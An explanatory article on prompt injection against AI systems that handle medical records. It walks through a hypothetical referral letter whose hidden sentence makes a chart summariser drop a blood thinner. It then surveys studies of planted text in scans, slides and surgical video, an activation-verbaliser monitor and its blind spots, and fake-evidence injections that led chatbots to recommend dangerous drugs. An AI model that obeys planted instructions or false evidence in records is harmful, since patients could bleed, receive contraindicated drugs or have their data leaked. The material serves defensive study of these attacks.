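# Prompt injection against AI systems that handle medical records

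## How AI systems read medical records, and how text in a record can steer them

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a large language model's input to change the model's output or actions. These models take in a passage of text and produce a continuation of it. Hospitals use them to summarise patients' charts, draft clinical notes and search records, and patients use them to understand their own test results. These tasks involve text written by many people, some of them outside the hospital, and each of them has some chance of influencing the output. An attack can lead to a wrong diagnosis, a wrong dose, an altered record or the release of confidential health data.

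### The records and the systems that read them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital chart that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. Part of it is coded data, such as laboratory values, drug orders and diagnoses, and the rest is prose, such as consultation notes, letters from other clinics and messages from the patient. In the United States, identifiable health data covered by the privacy law HIPAA is called protected health information (PHI), and whoever holds it has legal duties. Other software reads and writes the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and interface that divides a chart into separate items, such as a lab result or a letter, and lets programs request or create them.

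Doctors have adopted AI quickly, and 81% use it, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in Garewal's *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (2026). One common product is the AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note, often in SOAP format (what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment, and the plan). Inpatient nurses at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Florida now have a scribe from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, according to Pennic's *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (2026).

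A chart summariser works from what is already in the patient's record. Epic's new tool for outpatient visits pulls points from that record, and Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with it, according to Hughes's *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that clinicians can also query an Epic chart from inside ChatGPT for Healthcare, over FHIR interfaces that Epic describes as freely available.

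A long chart contains far more than a model needs to answer any one question, so many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a RAG assistant inside the Epic system of a European university hospital. The assistant draws on patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and the medical literature. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it.

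Patients can also use AI systems that read their records. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health lets users connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* describes a rival in Epic's patient portal that answers questions using the patient's chart and can add the patient to the queue for a virtual visit.

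That last ability makes Ask Emmie an agent: a model that can call tools, for instance to query a database, write an order or send a message. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built a test record system and gave agents 14 tools for using it. Some tools fetched lab results, diagnoses and clinical notes over FHIR, and others created prescriptions, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A task took 27 tool calls on average, and the software added the result of each call to the text the model read next. An agent working on one patient may therefore read dozens of pieces of the chart, any of which could contain a planted sentence. Some agents also have a memory, where they store records of past tasks to retrieve as examples for new ones. Those records can contain planted text too.

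Ordinary hospitals now use AI agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health-care security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was for Imprivata, a security company with an interest in the result, but product announcements also suggest that agents are spreading. Heidi, known for its scribe, now sells agents that carry out tasks (Pennic, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, 2026). In October 2026, Epic let its agents read from and act in other companies' apps (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026).

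### One sequence of text

The software around the model builds its input, the prompt, by joining the developer's instructions, the user's question and passages from the record end to end. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and || joins the two strings. For clinical systems, *The Model Knows Better* (2026) divides the added text into a trusted question q and an untrusted record r. The defender does not know which part of r, if any, an attacker wrote.

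The model splits the whole string into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and uses all of them to compute how likely each possible next token is. Nothing in that computation reliably marks the difference between an instruction and a fact. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this is what distinguishes the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and then insert the visitor's text where the database can treat it only as data. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser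 tell the command from its contents. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers label the parts of a model's input by putting delimiters around retrieved text, adding a warning that it is untrusted, or using role tags (special markers for system text, user text, tool output and so on). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

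*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a passage can outweigh the role tags around it. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical web text inside different role tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own step-by-step reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags labelled the entire conversation as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most. The paper also cites tests in which adaptive attacks, designed or revised with knowledge of the defence, succeeded almost every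 time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Better training might narrow that gap, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that it cannot close it. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted part of the prompt, both being equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

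Overlap is certain in the number lists that first enter the model, because a word such as "should" gets the same list wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that overlap also occurs deeper in the network, where context has altered the numbers, and their argument depends heavily on that assumption. They add that no finite amount of training can certify the right behaviour for all of the endless ways to encode the same content. Their theorem rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation, for instance with a program outside the model that decides which actions to allow. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (reported in Fortune, 2025).

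### A referral letter with one added sentence

Suppose a 71-year-old man needs a knee replacement, and an outside clinic sends the hospital a two-page referral letter. The letter accurately describes the knee and lists his medicines, including apixaban, a blood thinner that surgeons usually stop before such an operation. But someone has added a sentence in small, pale type at the foot of the second page that instructs any software summarising the letter to leave out the blood thinner.

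The hospital scans the letter, converts the image to text and files it in the EHR, where the pale type becomes ordinary text. A week later, the surgeon asks the chart assistant what matters for the operation. The assistant uses a plain search that ranks passages by how well they match her question, regardless of who wrote them, so a letter about the knee ranks high. The software then combines the hospital's instructions, the surgeon's question and the letter, including its last sentence, into one prompt. That prompt contains two instructions about the medication list, one from the hospital and one from a stranger. The model may well disregard the stranger's instruction. If it doesn't, the surgeon gets a fluent summary that gives the correct diagnosis and knee but omits apixaban.

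This omission is a failure of integrity, meaning that information people rely on is false or has been changed without authorization, even though no data has left the hospital. The danger is bleeding during the operation. To catch the omission, the surgeon would have to check the medicines herself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

A different sentence in the same spot could attack confidentiality by getting the assistant to send data to someone with no right to it. Suppose the assistant is an agent that can reply to referring clinics, and the sentence tells it to send the man's full history, including psychiatric notes, to an address the attacker controls. If the agent complies, the surgeon may still see a flawless summary even though the history has been sent out. Security engineers call this exfiltration. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026)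 splits such attacks into a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the letter is the source and the reply tool is the sink. The attack would have little effect on a summariser that cannot send anything.

In *Prompt injection attacks*, the British GP Armitage (2025) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let a single email make the assistant leak its user's data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers. Armitage worries that something similar could happen in general practice, where an agent might process incoming letters and arrange tests with access to thousands of patients' records.

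### What counts as prompt injection

The referral letter is an example of indirect injection, in which the system reads text planted in a letter, an image, a web page or a stored note. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the system. In direct injection, the person using the system types the hostile text. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical attacks, similarly distinguishes hostile instructions in the user's query from those in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. But OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for text from a third party, which excludes direct injection.

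The sentence in the letter could instead say, as if from the referring doctor and with no mention of software, that a haematologist stopped the apixaban three weeks ago. This is persuasive injection, which gives no order but presents a false clinical judgement, guideline or study.

Whether the haematology sentence counts as prompt injection is open to dispute. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, define prompt injection as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data, which would exclude the sentence because it is purely data. *The Model Knows Better* counts any text that an attacker inserts into the data to change the output. The wider definition suits medicine better, because the patient bleeds whether the inserted text is an instruction or a false statement, and even a perfect barrier between instructions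 and data would let the false statement through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that hostile data can still mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. Filters struggle as well. OpenAI compares spotting attacks that resemble social engineering to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a request for dangerous advice as fiction. In the letter case, the user is the surgeon, who is a victim. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap when a user types text made to look like the developer's instructions.

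Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection and changes the model itself. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 corrupted samples can compromise a medical model, however large the training set. Deleting a malicious letter from a patient's record would not repair such a model. A false guideline in a searchable library is often called poisoning too, but it leaves the model unchanged, so it belongs with indirect injection.

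Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) offers a way to measure invented content in medical summaries. In *PhysicianBench*, the best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks without being attacked. If a summary omits a blood thinner, the surgeon can't tell from the omission whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it. To find out whether the added sentence was responsible, someone would have to generate the summary several times with the sentence and several times without it.

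### Who can put text into a record

Many people can put text that steers an AI system into a medical record without breaking into anything. Patients fill in forms, send portal messages, upload documents and talk while a scribe listens. Outside clinics send letters, and Goh and colleagues name imported notes as a route into documentation systems. A clinic may send such text unknowingly if someone else has altered its files. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that injection can follow from ordinary data tampering.

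Insiders could also plant text in a record. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators as people with legitimate access to systems that collect data. They were considering training-data poisoning, but some of these jobs would let a person add a sentence to a chart. They also describe a campaign in which fake patients recite scripted histories for scribes to record, at a cost of $50,000 to $200,000. They know of no precedent and rate their confidence in the scenario as low. Planting a single sentence would be much cheaper, since one visit might be enough.

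A malicious software supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can insert text into the record, or into what the assistant reads alongside it, at many hospitals at once. If a system searches the web, anyone whose page it retrieves can also insert text, and one page can affect every hospital whose system retrieves it. A patient mostly writes in his own chart, where the likely aim is a summary that favours him, but his text could also affect other patients if the agent that reads it can open their records.

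Experimenters usually score such attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but each study sets its own goal. *The Model Knows Better* counts cases in which a system answered correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's chosen answer after it, while Ye and colleagues counted agents that leaked data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rates are often not comparable, so a higher percentage in one study does not mean a weaker system or a stronger attack.

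## Hidden instructions in scans and discharge letters

The hospital's scanning software had already converted the referral letter to text when the model received the sentence in it. Many models no longer need that step. A vision-language model accepts images along with text, and it can read lettering in the margin of a CT scan as well as a typed question. Early experiments on prompt injection in medicine used such images. In later experiments, researchers added discharge letters and asked how anyone would notice that an attack had worked.

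### Cancer images with an added instruction

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. There were three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic views of gastrointestinal tumours, and microscope images of stained tissue. The tests ran between June and September 2024 on models that their makers have long since replaced, so the results are out of date.

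The user made a harmless request for the model to describe the image and fill in a template. An added instruction told the model to name the organ and call it healthy. The researchers typed this instruction next to the request, wrote it beside the picture, or put it in an earlier picture in the same conversation. The lettering in the pictures was large and clear, dark grey on black, or tiny. People easily overlook tiny or dark grey lettering, and radiology images usually have a black background.

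The study included the four models that recognised the organ often enough, and excluded Google's Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images. A physician marked whether each answer reported the lesion. An answer counted as harmless if it included a statement that the pathology had been left out on instruction.

| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Attack success rate |
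|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is the difference between the two miss rates, although the paper gives 33 for Claude 3 Opus where subtraction gives 35. This measure excludes lesions that the model would have missed anyway, but it also limits how high the rate can go for a model that already misses many. The highest possible rate was 59 percentage points for Reka Core and 78 for GPT-4o, and the actual rates were 51 and 67. Both are 86% of the maximum, so Reka Core was no more resistant than GPT-4o, despite its lower attack success rate.

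Faint lettering worked about as well as clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. The miss rate fell from 69% with clear lettering to 14% with faint lettering for Claude 3 Opus, and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps those models could not read the faint letters, in which case a model that is better at reading images would be easier to attack. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm overall. Success also varied by type of image, from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides, but with three images of each type, only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

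Clusmann and colleagues then tried three defences: adding a sentence to the prompt asking for the highest ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content in the image, and combining the two. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical sentence cut successful attacks from 35 of 54 trials (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%), which the team attributes to Anthropic's alignment training. More than a quarter of the attacks still worked, even though none had been designed to get around the added sentence.

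### Labels that give no order

Text in an image can mislead a model without instructing it to do anything. Pathologists often write on glass slides, such as to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found pen marks on 18% of slides at five German institutions, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. They then added true or false labels to slides and asked three of the same models about tumour stage, affected lymph nodes or mutations. Accuracy was between 84% and 100% with true labels but fell to 0% for every model with false ones. Even the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre on a slide of prostate tissue usually produced the wrong diagnosis. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

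These were general commercial models. In its statement *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden centre that helped run the study, presumes that models trained specifically on pathology are less prone to the error, but the study did not test any.

A false label planted on purpose is an effective prompt injection, even against newer models. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026, *AI in Dermato-Oncology*) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 52 close-up skin images, half melanomas and half benign moles. They added a one-word label with the opposite of the true diagnosis, either in small type in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata. Accuracy fell from around 60% to between 0% and 1.9%.

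This is a worst case, because the attacker has to know the right answer to plant the wrong one. The models were also barely better than chance to begin with, so they had little ability to check the label against the image. A model that was good at reading skin images might resist a false label better.

More worryingly, the signs that a user might check did not reveal the wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. When asked three times about the same image, a model contradicted itself in 15% to 25% of cases without an injection, but gave the same wrong answer every time in at least 98% of cases with one. Answers about other things, such as the patient's age and the site of the lesion, hardly changed. A patient who asked a chatbot again to check its answer would therefore become more confident in a false result.

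In an operating theatre, planted text can look like output from the equipment. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false status messages on 100 short clips of surgery and colonoscopy. When the message appeared throughout the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. A message in only the first frame lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy to 44%.

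On ten clips with visible bleeding, a false all-clear made to look like a device readout lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%. A conspicuous all-clear had the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having staff watch the display is not a sufficient safeguard.

They also had the models write out their observations before deciding. Under attack, both the observations and the verdicts became less accurate. GPT-o4-mini-high judged the amount of blood correctly in 33% of runs, down from 73% without the attack. The written reasoning then supports the false conclusion, so a reader may not notice anything wrong.

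### Two checks on the same image

The second copy of the model in the 2024 tests seems to have failed as a supervisor partly because it received the same image as the first. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in an agent that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or not. The agent diagnoses each lesion in two ways. A search tool finds the five most similar photographs in a labelled collection and takes a majority vote of their labels, and a vision-language model reasons about the image and the search results. A disagreement between the two diagnoses means that something has gone wrong.

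The planted text, placed over the lesion in low contrast, often misled both. When the software cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, the letters stayed large enough for the search tool to read, and both diagnoses were wrong in 55% of cases. Both were wrong in 35% of cases when the tool searched with the whole photograph, because shrinking it to the tool's input size made the letters too small to read reliably. The two versions were almost equally accurate on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that one was easier to mislead.

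When only two diagnoses are possible, two wrong answers always agree, so comparing the tool's answer with the model's can catch only the cases where exactly one is wrong. If *t* is the share of cases where only the tool errs, *m* the share where only the model errs and *b* the share where both do, the comparison catches (*t* + *m*) / (*t* + *m* + *b*) of all faulty cases. That was 57% with the whole photograph and 29% with the crop. Paul and colleagues recommend checks that do not interpret the same picture again, such as a record of where it came from. A program that looked for lettering flagged 83% of the altered images, but such a filter cannot protect letters, which are supposed to contain text.

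### How a verbaliser turns activations into text

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for medical prompt injection inside the model, between the input and the answer. The team includes several researchers from the 2025 cancer study. They examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes text.

To make the numbers readable, they used a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser, V, receives one activation, *h*, and writes a short description of it in English. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training makes the average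 squared error as small as possible:

L = E‖*h* − R(V(*h*))‖²

A description can score well only if it carries information about the activation. The developers report the score as 1 − L/variance, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 if it recovers the activation perfectly. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. A plain copy has never had an activation as input and produces nonsense when given one, so the developers first train it on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty keeps the language ordinary. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this prevents descriptions that the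 reconstructor can exploit but no human can understand.

No part of the training directly rewards truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Hauke and colleagues built their monitor from a verbaliser that anyone can download. For a discharge letter, it works like this:

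1. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, receives the letter and a question and writes an answer.
2. The software runs the letter and the answer through Gemma once more. For every token of the answer it saves the activation at layer 41 of 62, a list of 5,376 numbers.
3. The verbaliser receives each list, with no access to the letter, and writes a short description.
4. The software joins the descriptions into one text.
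5. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, acts as judge. It receives this text and decides whether it shows signs of an injected instruction. In a separate run, it decides the same about Gemma's answer.

The judge never receives the letter, so the planted instruction cannot manipulate it directly. The judge's instructions describe types of attack, such as unwarranted reassurance or product promotion, but mention no particular drug or case.

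### Omitted diagnoses

The tests used 50 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records, and 19 images from the earlier cancer study, which reports 18 cases. In the first attack, the user asked Gemma for the key pathologies in the record, and planted text made it write a short, cheerful paragraph with no diagnoses, abnormal results or medicines. In the second, the user asked which blood-pressure treatment to give, and planted text made Gemma favour nifedipine, along with aspirin, while sounding neutral.

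The researchers delivered each attack in two ways, through a passage disguised as the institution's style guide and through forged role tags. In the images, the text appeared in faint grey below the picture.

| Attack | Input | Delivery | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted diagnoses | Letters | Style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omitted diagnoses | Letters | Forged role tags | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
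| Omitted diagnoses | Images | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Omitted diagnoses | Images | Forged role tags | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Covert drug advice | Letters | Style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Covert drug advice | Letters | Forged role tags | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Covert drug advice | Images | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Covert drug advice | Images | Forged role tags | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

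The judge raised false alarms on at most 2 of 50 clean letters and 1 of 19 clean images, whichever text it was given.

One of the letters was about a patient with kidney cancer. Gemma's answer named the cancer without the attack, but with the attack it was a general reassurance, which the judge did not flag. The judge did flag the verbaliser's text for that reassuring answer, which included the phrase "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout".

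Human readers did no better at catching the omissions. Two physicians, a second-year resident and a board-certified specialist, reviewed 234 of Gemma's answers using the judge's instructions and flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. They did not have the original letters, so the result applies to anyone who relies on the summary alone, like the surgeon in the apixaban example.

The results for drug advice were different. In the image cases, the physicians flagged on average 87% of the answers when the attack used the style guide and 74% when it used forged tags. The judge had flagged only 53% and 21% when it read the answers, compared with 95% and 79% when it used the internal state. The difference between the physicians' rates and these higher rates was not statistically significant. Much of the monitor's apparent advantage in this task therefore came from how poorly the judge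 read the answers.

The agreement figures also suggest this. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78 between the two physicians but 0.36 and 0.26 between the judge and each physician. Hauke and colleagues attribute the low values to the rarity of flagged answers. But the physicians scored the same answers and agreed well with each other, so rarity is unlikely to be the main reason.

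### The drug recommendation that the monitor missed

The monitor did worst against the most effective attack. When a letter contained an instruction with forged role tags to favour nifedipine, Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 cases. The judge flagged 7 of these cases from Gemma's internal state and none from its answers. No answer referred to an instruction, and nifedipine appeared among other drugs of its class, as it might in a sensible recommendation.

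The style guide was easier to notice because Gemma's answers often revealed it. In 30 of the 50 letter cases and 18 of the 19 image cases, the answer cited an institutional prescribing note as the reason for the choice of drug. Nearly all of the judge's detections from the letter answers came from these citations.

It is unclear why the forged tags were so hard to detect in the letters. Nifedipine is a real treatment for high blood pressure, so a model's internal activity when recommending it may be much the same whether or not an attacker chose the drug. The tags may also have made the instruction look like a legitimate one from the developer, which would fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models confuse the sources of text. Neither explanation has been tested. It is also unclear why the same tags were easy to detect in the image cases, although they produced the nifedipine recommendation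 in only 9 of 19 answers there.

Hauke and colleagues repeated the letter experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta. The omission results held up. Using the internal state, the judge flagged 49 of 50 style-guide attacks and all 50 forged-tag attacks, while using the answers it flagged 13 and none. The drug results got worse, with the judge flagging 17 of 50 style-guide attacks and 6 of 50 forged-tag attacks. It flagged just as many clean letters as forged-tag attacks, so a flag did not help tell the two apart.

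The monitor seems good at detecting a change in the character of a whole answer, but bad at detecting one plausible drug. The omission attack in this study removed every diagnosis and medicine, whereas the sentence in the referral letter removed only apixaban and left the rest of the summary correct. Nobody has tested the monitor on an omission that small, and the nifedipine result is a reason to doubt that it would do as well.

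### Whether the verbaliser describes the model or itself

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might be reporting its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined this objection with two older kinds of verbaliser. It began with the quizzes that earlier researchers had used to show that such tools work, which asked, for example, which currency a country uses. Given only the input text and no activations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as the better of the two verbalisers.

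Next they trained a model on facts about invented people. Verbalisers that had not learned these facts scored zero at reading them from the model's activations. The researchers then taught the facts only to the verbaliser and gave it activations from a model that had never learned them. Its accuracy was between 12% and 50%, depending on the method and the question, and the correct answers could only have come from the verbaliser itself.

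This is strong evidence against taking a description at face value, but it weakens the injection results less. In the omission test with the style guide, the judge flagged 1 of 50 clean letters and 49 of 50 injected ones. The verbaliser's background knowledge cannot account for that gap, because Hauke's team used the same verbaliser on both sets of letters.

A second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the verbaliser may simply be paraphrasing the planted instruction, because the activations contain a good deal of information about the text the model has just processed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve test models trained to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. A verbaliser built for the original model named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Models with different secrets gave different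 results on the same text, so the verbaliser must have picked up something besides the text.

That shows what natural language autoencoders can do, but not what happened with the discharge letters. The uncertainty may not matter to a hospital that only wants an alarm, since a paraphrase of the planted instruction works equally well as a warning. It matters more for the claim in the title of Hauke's paper, that the model knows something it does not say. It also matters for the judge's safety, because if the verbaliser can paraphrase planted text, an attacker might be able to write an instruction that survives the paraphrase and influences the judge, though nobody has tried this.

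### From 50 letters to a working hospital

Fifty letters are enough to show a large effect but too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With 1 false alarm in 50 clean letters, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. Suppose the rate is 2% and a hospital summarises 10,000 letters a month, five of which contain an attack. The monitor would raise about 200 false alarms and at most five real ones, and staff would have to check them all. The image results are even less certain, since detecting 18 of 19 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 75% to 99%.

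The monitor also needs access to the model's activations. The researchers could record these because Gemma and Llama are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet receives only the answers, so the vendor would have to run the monitor. Anthropic, at least, has shown that it can, having used autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. No one has published a test of the method against medical injections in a commercial model of that kind.

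Hospitals that run their own models may also adapt them to local needs, which changes their activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a verbaliser still works on lightly adapted copies of its original model, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest of the four models they tried.

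The computation required is another obstacle, because the verbaliser has to write a description for every token of every answer. Hauke and colleagues cite a simpler detector, PIShield, which also uses activations but applies a linear classifier to them. In its developers' tests, it missed 1.4% of injections and falsely flagged 0.5% of clean inputs. PIShield doesn't need to generate text, but it does need labelled examples of attacks, and it produces a score rather than a description that a person can read. Hauke's team suggests combining the two approaches to close the gap on forged role tags.

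The monitor currently runs only after the answer has been generated, but a smaller experiment in the same paper hints at an earlier signal. The researchers gave Gemma 20 openly unsafe medical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and verbalised its activations while it was still processing them. Descriptions of a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests that Gemma refused, all six that it fulfilled, and none of 20 harmless questions. The signal could therefore mark a request as suspect but could not predict whether Gemma would refuse it. Unlike an instruction hidden in a letter, these requests were obviously unsafe.

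The people who wrote these attacks were not trying to get past the monitor, and the judge's instructions described the types of attack it was about to face. Hauke and colleagues say the strongest test still to be done is against attacks built to evade the monitor. An attacker would have little trouble preparing, since the verbaliser, the judge model and the code for the whole experiment are all public.

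## False evidence added to a patient's conversation with a chatbot

In the hospital cases, the planted text was in a letter or an image. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home may send only messages, not documents. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether text secretly added to those messages could make a model recommend a dangerous treatment. Some of the added text was fake research, so the study partly tests persuasive injection.

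### Twelve complaints and two kinds of added text

Lee's team, mostly physicians in South Korea, wrote 12 scenarios, each with a patient's complaint and a treatment for the attacker to promote. Every dialogue had six turns. The patient described the problem (turn 1), the conversation moved to an assessment (turn 2), and the patient asked for a treatment (turn 3). The model gave its main recommendation at turn 4. The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe (turn 5) and got follow-up advice (turn 6). In half of the dialogues, software added the attacker's text to the patient's message at turn 3.

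The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, small general-purpose models of a kind that health services with little money often use. Each model went through each of the 12 scenarios three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 dialogues with the injection and 108 without.

In seven scenarios, the attack was a context-aware suggestion, which used details the patient had given to tailor a product recommendation. It promoted red ginseng to patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, cancer, rectal bleeding or an infection in pregnancy, and the opioid oxycodone to patients with a bad cough. Some real evidence supports certain uses of ginseng and opioids, and Lee and colleagues think this makes the advice ambiguous enough not to trigger a model's safeguards.

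The other five scenarios used invented meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) or invented guideline excerpts, attributed to reputable sources. These promoted oxycodone for a tension headache or toothache, and the painkiller meperidine for a patient on a type of antidepressant that can make it fatal. For pregnant patients, they promoted thalidomide for nausea and methotrexate combined with ginseng. Thalidomide and methotrexate both cause severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with malformed limbs after doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for nausea around 1960.

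### Unsafe advice at turn 4 and turn 6

An attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation at turn 4. Of the 108 attacks, 102 succeeded (94.4%), while the models gave such advice in 4 of the 108 dialogues without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave unsafe advice in all 36 of their attacked dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and gave no unsafe advice in three of the dialogues about oxycodone for a cough.

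| Promoted treatment | Attacked dialogues | Unsafe at turn 4 | Still unsafe at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 | 45 | 41 |
| Oxycodone | 36 | 33 | 18 |
| Thalidomide, or methotrexate with ginseng, in pregnancy | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Meperidine with an interacting antidepressant | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| All | 108 | 102 | 75 |

At turn 6, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the bad advice in 75 of the 108 dialogues (69.4%). Gemini repeated it in 31 of 36 dialogues, GPT-4o-mini in 30 of 36 and Haiku in 14 of 36. The attack doesn't account for all of the oxycodone figure, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at turn 6 in 10 of 36 dialogues without an attack.

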